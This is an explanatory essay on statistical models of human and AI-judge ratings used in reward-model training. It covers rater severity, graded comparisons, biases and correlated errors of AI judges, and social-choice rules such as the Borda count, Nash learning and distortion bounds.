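Judges who lack skill can't report which flaws they miss, so someone else has to find out. Developers could partly measure this by planting known flaws in programs and counting how often judges catch them. This only works for flaws that the developers can recognise themselves, which excludes those that only the AI system understands.

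## Ratings on a scale, from people and from AI judges

Two people can see the same strengths and flaws in an answer and still score it differently, because one gives five stars freely and the other rarely does. This habit makes no difference when people compare two answers, but a model of ratings has to describe how people use the scale as well as what they think of the answer. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and attitudes, developed such models for exams and surveys, and researchers now apply them to AI judges.

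### From a hidden value to a number of stars

As in Thurstone's model, the rater's impression of an answer is its reward $r$ plus random noise. The rater cuts the line of possible impressions at thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$ and gives one star below the first threshold, two stars between the first and the second, and so on. If the noise is logistic, this is the ordered logit model, in which the rating $z$ has the probabilities

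$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r), \qquad P(z = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - r)$$

with $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and the last threshold at $+\infty$. A thumbs-up is the special case with a single threshold.

With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, an answer with a reward of 1 gets one to five stars with probabilities of 2%, 10%, 38%, 38% and 12%. Raising the reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.48 stars to the average, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.32, because ratings stop at five. Averages therefore understate the differences between very good answers. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticize language model leaderboards for routinely treating the steps of a scale as equal, an error that more data cannot fix.

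### Strict and lenient raters

The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for survey questions about hateful comments. For chatbot answers it reads

$$\log \frac{P(z = k+1)}{P(z = k)} = r_i - \delta_d - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the height of the step from $k$ stars to $k+1$. Severity raises all of a rater's steps by the same amount. The model can't describe someone who avoids both ends of the scale, which would take a separate set of thresholds for that person.

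Suppose answer A has a reward of 1, and answers B and C both have a reward of 0. The strict rater has a severity of 1 and the lenient rater −1. There is one criterion, with $\delta = 0$, and the steps are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The strict rater scores A, the lenient rater scores B, and both score C. The model expects these averages:

| Answer | True reward | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
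| A | 1 | 3.0 | – |
| B | 0 | – | 3.9 |
| C | 0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

B averages 3.9 stars and A averages 3.0, although A is better. The ratings of C make it possible to correct this error. In the model, averages of 2.1, 3.0 and 3.9 correspond to values of −1, 0 and 1 for reward minus severity. C gets −1 from the strict rater and 1 from the lenient one, so their severities differ by 2. If the program sets the average severity to zero, the strict rater's severity is 1 and the lenient rater's is −1, so A's reward is 0 + 1 = 1 and B's is 1 − 1 = 0.

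Without C, or some chain of shared answers linking the two raters, we could not tell a good answer scored by a strict rater from a poor answer scored by a lenient one, even with unlimited data. In practice, estimating severity also requires many shared answers, because a single score is noisy.

### What a rating reveals and what a comparison reveals

Comparisons avoid severity altogether. The Rasch model shows why, in its simplest form with only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The log odds of a thumbs-up are then $r - \alpha$. Take the raters who approve of exactly one of two answers. For any of them,

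$$\frac{P(\text{A up, B down})}{P(\text{A down, B up})} = \frac{e^{r_A - \alpha}}{e^{r_B - \alpha}} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

The severity cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model. If A is better by 1, 73% of these raters approve of A, however strict they are.

Raters, though, often give both answers the same rating. If the answers have rewards of 1 and 0, a rater with a severity of 0.5 approves of exactly one answer 53% of the time. A rater with a severity of 3 does so only 16% of the time and usually rejects both.

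When a rater rejects both answers, the ratings also show that the rater considers both bad, which a comparison cannot express. Developers can use ratings to find the reward at which a typical rater is undecided between accepting and rejecting an answer. This gives them a standard for acceptable answers, which Bradley–Terry rewards lack, but it shifts if raters become stricter or more lenient.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest using both ratings and comparisons. Ratings can be cheaper and quickly show roughly how good each item is, while early comparisons may waste money on finding out which of the two worst items is slightly better. Later, comparisons are better at ordering the items near the top. A comparison can also give information about items that weren't in it. If A beats B and C beats D, a win for B over C is evidence that A is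 better than D. Goldberger and Rudi warn that programs that choose the next question by how much it reduces uncertainty can overvalue ratings, because a rating reduces uncertainty about the average quality of all the items, which doesn't help show which ones are best.

### Why unknown thresholds are expensive

In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025), the raters make no mistakes and agree on the order of the items. Each rater gives a thumbs-up to every item above a personal threshold, which the platform doesn't know. The ratings distinguish two items only if some rater's threshold falls between them.

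Suppose the items' values and the raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two items differ by 0.001, an average of 1,000 raters are needed before one separates the pair. Among randomly placed items, some pairs are so close that the expected number of raters needed for a perfect ranking is infinite. Villemaud and colleagues proved that for a nearly perfect ranking, the number of raters has to grow with the square of the number of items $n$. With $m$ raters, the worst possible error, added up over the ranks of all the items, is about $2n^2/m$ when $m$ is much larger than $n$. For 100 items, this error is about 20 places with 1,000 raters and 2 places with 10,000.

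Sorting $n$ items by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ questions, and 100 × log₂ 100 is only about 660. The gap between the two methods is wider if the thresholds cluster where there are few items, as when nearly all the raters are lenient and nearly all the answers are good. Noise would make both methods require more questions. In the model every rater is new, but a developer who keeps the same raters for months can learn their thresholds and send each of them answers they are likely to rate differently.

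### When finer scales help and when they hurt

Comparison forms can have scales too, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proved that using these labels can make a ranking worse, even though they seem to contain more information than a bare choice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) got better reward models by using them. The two papers make opposite assumptions about what a strong label means.

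In Xu and colleagues' model, the label $k$ is positive if the rater favours A, negative if the rater favours B, and larger in size for a stronger preference. When A is better by $\Delta$,

$$P(k) \propto \exp\big(\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\Delta) + \psi(k)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function with $\phi(-\Delta) = -\phi(\Delta)$, and $\psi$ depends only on the size of $k$. Adding the probabilities of $k$ and $-k$ gives

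$$P(\text{strength } k) = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{\sum_j e^{\psi(j)}}$$

In this model, the strength of a rating doesn't depend on the gap $\Delta$. A rater is as likely to say "much better" about two nearly equal answers as about a brilliant and a terrible one, so the strength is noise. Suppose 73% of raters choose A, and the strengths 1, 2 and 3 occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A program that adds up the signed strengths needs about 25% more votes to be equally reliable as one that counts each vote as 1.

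Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered logit to the gap between the two rewards. With thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, raters who favour A call it "much better" 37% of the time when the true gap is 1 and 77% of the time when it is 3, so the strength of a rating now gives a lot of information about the gap.

The data behind Xu and colleagues' model don't show which assumption is right. Xu and colleagues found that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers, but the ordered logit produces the same pattern if most pairs are closely matched. A better test would be to check whether raters say "much better" more often about pairs on which nearly everybody picks the same answer. The theorem also concerns a program that adds up strengths as numbers. A maximum-likelihood fit of Xu and colleagues' own model would not use the strengths,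 and would lose no information by leaving them out.

### Training on "slightly better"

Developers had already tried to use graded labels in reward-model training. The Llama 2 team, for example, experimented with requiring a gap of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers come from intuition and need new tuning whenever the scale changes. Their method learns the thresholds together with the rewards, by minimising

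$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s)\big], \qquad s = \hat r(x,y_A) - \hat r(x,y_B)$$

where the two thresholds are the boundaries of the label that the rater chose. The derivative shows how hard each label pushes on the estimated gap $s$:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) + \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s) - 1$$

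With the thresholds at −2, 0 and 2 again, a vote for A has these effects:

| Estimated gap | Bradley–Terry | "A is slightly better" | "A is much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.88 |
| 1 | +0.27 | 0 | +0.73 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.68 | +0.27 |

Every vote for A widens the reward gap under Bradley–Terry, whereas the ordinal loss uses a rating of "slightly better" to narrow a gap that is too large. The method still needs a penalty on large thresholds, because once every example is in the right interval, training could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

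Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets with seven-level human labels and tested each on two benchmarks. The version with mirror-image thresholds for A and B had the best average in 7 of the 12 cases, so it improved results, but not consistently. In one test it predicted the human label to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 49% for reward models trained with older methods and given thresholds afterwards. The new model also made 282 ranking errors on one benchmark, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, and its average error was 87% smaller. The 87% is harder to interpret because a penalty on the thresholds can shrink all the rewards, and the errors along with them.

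Shifting the labels by one level hardly changed the results, because the thresholds moved to compensate. But the method uses one set of thresholds for all raters, so if one rater always chooses "much better" and another never does, the model treats the difference as information about the answers.

### AI judges and their error terms

An AI judge can replace the human rater without changing the rest of the training. The judge takes the developer's instructions and criteria, the prompt and the answers as input, and outputs a score or a choice. For the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, GPT-4 scored answers from many language models on several aspects, each on a five-point scale. Developers can treat the higher-scoring answer in a pair as the chosen one and train the reward model on the pair with the usual loss, so that it learns the judge's preferences.

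Katoch and colleagues add the judge's known biases to the Bradley–Terry model. Written out with a term for length, their formula is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \lambda_A - \lambda_B\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first, $\ell$ is an answer's length in standard deviations, $b$ is the effect of length, and $\lambda$ is the judge's affinity for the model that wrote the answer. The model was fitted to GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The estimate for length was 0.16, which gives the longer of two equally good answers 54% of the votes if it is one standard deviation longer. The estimate for answers from the judge's own family was 0.41, which gives such an answer 60% of the votes if the two are otherwise equal. The estimate for position was −0.17, which favours the second answer, but its printed confidence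 interval includes zero.

The family effect is the hardest to measure. If GPT-4 is the only judge, any preference it has for OpenAI's models can't be distinguished from higher quality in those models without another judge or human ratings of the same answers. Katoch and colleagues report no interval for this effect. The position effect is the easiest to handle, because an AI judge can compare the same pair in both orders without remembering its first verdict, so $\gamma$ helps each answer once.

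### What a language model would pay for a view

Economists can also use the logit model to measure what a language model trades off against what. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), language models chose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, 240 times, with no information about the user. The rooms differed in price and in six other features. A multinomial logit model gives each feature a coefficient $\beta$, and the willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that would exactly cancel its appeal:

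$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

GPT-4o's coefficients are 7.44 for access to the hotel club and −5.52 for every 1,000 Hong Kong dollars, so club access was worth about HK\$1,350 (7.44 ÷ 5.52 × 1,000). Unlike raw rewards, these ratios put estimates from different models and from people on the same scale, because a noisier chooser's coefficients are all smaller by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

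| Feature (HK\$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The guests' figures come from an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. Compared with those guests, all three language models undervalued the view and overvalued the club. These numbers may not reflect preferences, because the prompt described the club in more detail than the other features. When Reusens and colleagues cut breakfast and cocktails from the description, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. When the prompt described a user whose company was paying, Gemini's choices implied a value of HK\$92,562 for the club, which means that price had almost stopped affecting them. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest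 room every time, so there was no trade-off to estimate. Several smaller models kept picking the first room.

A developer can still use the method to check a judge. The developer could vary the length, tone and accuracy of answers, as the experiment varied rooms, and calculate how much lost accuracy another hundred words would offset in the judge's ratings. Because the ratings are sensitive to wording, the estimate would hold only for the instructions used in the test.

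### Severe judges and skipped categories

AI judges differ in severity far more than trained people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, but the judges' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation with human marks is the usual check on AI judges, and it cannot detect differences in severity because it stays the same if a judge takes 219 points off every essay. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained people differed by about 1%.

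A judge that is equally severe on every answer does no harm in training, because its error is constant, but changing the judge can cause problems. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. If a developer updates the judge and compares new scores with old ones, the chatbot can seem to have got worse, just as answer A seemed worse with the strict rater. Calibrating on 30 to 100 essays with human marks was enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. With the worst choice of pass mark, this reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%.

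Some judges also use the scale in a way that makes its middle categories meaningless. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the Rasch model to nine language models' answers about hateful comments. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated steps were in the wrong order. If the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is at 1 and the step from "neutral" to "agree" is at −1, a comment at 0 gets "neutral" only 16% of the time and each of the other labels 42% of the time, and "neutral" isn't the most likely label for any comment. The models still agreed well with each other on these questions. People had trouble with some of the same scales, and the original survey's designers had already reduced the genocide question to two categories.

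### Errors that do not average out

Of the standard assumptions about human raters, independent errors carry over worst to AI judges.

Asking one judge repeatedly removes only the randomness in its output. In Sunkavalli's data, two calls per essay were enough for a highly repeatable mark, but more calls didn't bring the marks up to human accuracy. With the randomness switched off, the judge gives the same verdict every time, so repetition adds nothing, and we can't estimate the gap between two answers from how often the judge chooses each one.

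Adding different judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the answer key. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. A test on preferences between chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

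Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations. But larger panels have given similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) still found about two effective votes with 32 judges. They could improve small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even language models and a different kind of AI judge make correlated errors, including in the vendors' more expensive versions.

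AI judges also have trouble with different criteria than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 news summaries, then looked at where the ratings differed most from each model's predictions. The AI judges had more trouble rating whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble rating whether it was coherent. The AI judges were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may have trouble with other criteria. Still, a developer should not assume that an AI judge is reliable wherever people are.

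Independence matters even more when the judge trains a related model. If a chatbot and its judge both treat the same false claim as true, the judge will reward the claim and training will reinforce it, whereas a human rater might have caught it. Kohli cites a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors afterwards can reduce the number of trusted labels the developer needs by more than half.

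### How well AI judges agree with people

Despite these problems, several evaluations found that an AI judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *AlphaDiana* (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol and two people label the errors in failed runs by AI agents. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared a judge with six people on whether chatbot answers broke given rules, and *CulturalRiddles* (2026) did the same on whether answers to riddles from many cultures were correct. Cohen's κ measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieve.

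| Evaluation | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | 88.0%, κ = 0.54 | 86.8%, κ = 0.47 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| *CulturalRiddles* | κ = 0.79 to 0.81 | close to the judges' |

The first two rows have nearly the same percentage agreement but different κ values. The figures for *AlphaDiana* imply that raters would agree about 74% of the time by chance, so 88% is less impressive there. Agreement is lower for judgments about quality. Cong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the estimates from three experts and those from their seven larger AI judges, but only 0.37 between all the people and all the AI judges.

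An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate than a group of them. Suppose each person gets 93% of yes-or-no labels right and makes mistakes independently. Two people then agree 87% of the time, and a judge that is also 93% accurate agrees with each of them just as often. A majority vote of nine such people is wrong in only about one in 6,000 cases. If the judge makes the same mistakes on every call, a majority vote over nine calls is still wrong 7% of the time, and training pushes the chatbot towards those mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles*, the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

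### Hired raters who use AI

Some labels collected as human feedback may come from AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Another said people did it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

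The contractors' work can include rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, but the report doesn't establish that AI produced the ratings rather than written comments or other material. It also doesn't show how common the practice is, since it relies on a few anonymous sources. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In the Boltzmann choice model, that rater's $\beta$ is zero when choosing at random and negative when picking the worst.

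If some raters copy an AI judge, the judge's measured agreement with people will be too high. For example, if a judge agrees with independent people 87% of the time, and 20% of the supposedly human labels come from that same judge, measured agreement rises to about 90%. Copied ratings are hard to catch. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but only speed is a usable clue when a rater just clicks a star rating.

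## Feedback from many people who disagree

Developers usually pool the clicks of many raters and fit one reward model to them, as if a single person had made every click. This does no harm if the raters want the same things and differ only by noise, but if they want different things, their clicks are more like votes. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has many rules for counting votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the view that fitting one reward to such data applies one of those rules, although nobody chose that rule.

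Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users in the first group pick A 88% of the time and users in the second pick it 2% of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 54% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to all the comparisons scores A 0.14 higher than B, and a chatbot trained hard on it will give A almost every time. But B's average utility across all users is higher than A's by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4.

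Collecting more comparisons would only confirm the 54%. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large differences in utility, so the votes barely reflect how strongly the minority dislikes an option. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of users favour an option by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% dislike it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however strong the dislike becomes.

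### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the voting rule behind the standard fit. It is the Borda count, named after an 18th-century Frenchman, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. For an answer $y$ and a randomly drawn rival $y'$,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

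The proof is short. As in the example with unequal attention, a Bradley–Terry fit that can give each answer any reward reproduces each answer's share of wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so ranking answers by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Other respectable rules can give other orders. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Majorities then prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Every voter is consistent, but the group's preferences run in a circle. (Uneven attention can produce such cycles even among people who agree.)

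| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | counts all pairwise wins | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A |
| Copeland | counts majorities won | three-way tie |

A reward model fitted to all these comparisons would score C at 0.12, B at 0.06 and A at −0.17. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. This can change which answer wins, even though it looks like data cleaning.

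The Borda count uses only the position of an answer in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, even though the students who need it care a great deal about it.

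Raters can also gain by lying. If two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A claim to rank them B, A, C, C's total falls from 25 wins to 23 and A's rises from 20 to 22. B, their first choice, stays at 24 and comes first.

The same result applies to anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the instructions a rater received. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for the model trained on both.

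Their remedy is to predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is both very helpful and very harmful gets a wide range, so scoring answers by the bottom of their range penalises it. One version cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. The method needs no record of who judged what, but it penalises any answer that raters disagree about, even if they differ only in taste.

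### Mixed logit, and what one click per person leaves out

Economists usually model varied tastes with mixed logit. Each person has their own weights $w$ on an option's features $x$, and the model averages the logistic formula over the distribution $g$ of weights in the population:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)\,g(w)\,dw$$

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to direct preference optimisation in *MixDPO*, letting the strength of preference vary from one comparison to the next. They tested the method on PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values among more than 1,500 people. It fitted the preferences of demographic subgroups better on average than the standard method did, without fitting the pooled data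 noticeably worse. But the strength of preference is always positive, so in the model everyone favours the same answer and people differ only in how strongly they favour it. Applied to the 54% vote for A, the method would still rank A first.

A full mixture would allow opposite tastes. The trouble is estimating one when each person compares a pair once, because very different populations produce the same vote:

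| Population | Votes for A | Average advantage of A | Same choice if asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours A by 0.14 | 54% | 0.14 | 50% |
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 4 | 54% | −0.40 | 86% |
| 50% favour A by 5, 50% favour B by 2.47 | 54% | 1.27 | 92% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always correctly rank options by average utility from comparisons of this kind, even if the comparisons are unlimited and raters make no mistakes.

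If people answered the same question twice with independent noise, the share who repeated their choice would distinguish the three populations, as the last column of the table shows. In practice, people may remember their first answer, so it is better to ask each person about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that in models where utility is a weighted sum of features, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, under mild conditions. In another model, asking people to pick the best of three answers does nearly the same. These theorems assume idealised populations, but it takes developers little effort to record which choices came from the same rater.

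### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep one comparison per person and add an assumption instead. Let $\bar u$ be the average utility in the population. If people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every user who likes A more than average there is another who likes it less by the same amount, then the majority is always right about the average:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\bar u(A) - \bar u(B)\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

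To see why, suppose A and B have the same average utility. By symmetry, deviations of any given size are as common towards A as towards B, so the vote splits evenly. Raising A's average utility can then only raise its share. Mixed logit with normally distributed tastes, the version economists use most, satisfies the assumption.

The sign estimator therefore picks the reward function that agrees with as many votes as possible. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of the votes that the function mispredicts, ignoring the size of the reward gap between answers. Both methods follow the majority on a single pair of answers, but they differ when one reward function has to cover many pairs. Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of people's tastes, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. A user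 with a gap of 2 between two answers has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.105. With a gap of 4, the variance is 0.018, so the user with the stronger preference counts for about a sixth as much.

They tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, without forcing the users' tastes to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average tastes fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the estimate contradicted the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. This is a useful gain from changing one line of the training code, though 41° is still a large error.

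The 60–40 example violates the symmetry assumption. The average gap is 0.4 in favour of B, but the majority's gap is 2.4 away from that average in one direction and the minority's is 3.6 away in the other. The sign estimator picks A, as the standard fit does. Symmetry is least plausible in cases like the Pell Grant, where a few people need something badly and the rest find it slightly boring.

### How much average utility a method can lose

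If no method can always find the best answer, one can still ask how bad the result can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, a concept from voting theory. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and compare the policy that a method produces with the best one available:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}}$$

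On this scale, the majority in the 60–40 example gets 0.5 from A and 0 from B, and the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The average value across everyone is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the best average is 1.33 times what a chatbot that always gives A achieves. Distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations.

It depends on the rationality parameter $\beta$. Each user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, so $\beta$ says how reliably someone picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one. If they get it wrong 1% of the time, $\beta$ is log 99, or about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

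$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that works without a reward model, achieves exactly this. For RLHF with no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, they proved an upper bound equal to the square of the same expression.

| Errors between best and worst | β | Nash learning | RLHF without a penalty, at most |
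|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Oddly, the guarantees get worse as raters get more reliable, because only the frequency of their mistakes reveals how much they care.

The unavoidable loss arises because different populations can produce the same data. For example, suppose $\beta = 4.6$ and 10% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the other 90% get 0 from A and 0.048 from every other answer. The minority nearly always votes for A and the majority leans slightly against it. These effects cancel, so A wins half its comparisons, and all the other pairs split evenly too. A has an average utility of 0.1 and the rest have 0.043, but the votes don't distinguish A from the others, so a method choosing among hundreds of answers has to guess and will almost always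 miss A.

RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.22 from A and 0 from B, while the other 4% get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, but the reference policy almost never writes C, so training can in effect only choose between A and B. With $\beta = 4.6$, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets the higher reward. Training then favours B over A, although A has a higher average utility (0.21 against 0.04) and would win 70% of direct comparisons with B. Gölz and colleagues show that such losses can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that they have no limit if developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

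These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when the comparisons come from a very different source than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how well RLHF performs when both come from the same model, which is closer to ordinary practice.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing scores for single answers with a preference model, a network that takes two answers and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a random person prefers the first. Because the network doesn't score answers individually, it can represent a cycle of preferences as easily as a ranking.

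The preference model defines a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the chance that people prefer their policy's answer. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Since the game has the same rules for both players, this policy wins at least half the time against any other. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. For a single prompt and no penalty for drift, it is equivalent to an old voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks a winner at random with odds set by the voters' preferences.

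Among the 23 voters, A leads B by 1 vote, B leads C by 3 and C leads A by 7. The solution gives each option a share proportional to the lead between the other two: 3 parts A, 7 parts B and 1 part C, or 27%, 64% and 9%. Against an opponent who always plays A, for example, B loses by 1 vote with weight 7 and C wins by 7 votes with weight 1, so the two cancel. C, which the standard fit ranks first, gets the smallest share. The lie that made B win under the Borda count would backfire here, cutting B's share from 64% to 43%, although other lies may work.

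Munos and colleagues train the policy through self-play. They generate one answer from the current policy and one from a blend of the current and initial policies, and use the predicted preference between the two answers as the reward. Simple self-play can be unstable, so *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a stabilising step and proves that the final policy converges.

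Munos and colleagues argue that such a policy better reflects a population's diversity, because a slight change in who votes shifts the shares only slightly, whereas an RLHF policy can jump from always giving one answer to always giving another. This holds when preferences form a cycle, but when one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning always gives that answer, so in the 60–40 example it gives A to everyone. Nash learning has the best guarantee on average utility that single comparisons allow, but it can still miss the answer with the highest average. A random choice is also an odd way to settle some questions. Users might well mind getting one of three policies on medical advice at random, even though they may not mind getting one of three poems that way.

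### Axioms, and a unanimous vote that loses

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Conitzer and colleagues start from the most famous result, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required such a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to rank A and B based only on how individuals rank A and B. He showed that only dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meet both conditions. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the second condition has to be given up. They recommend deciding openly whom to ask, in what form and how to combine the answers.

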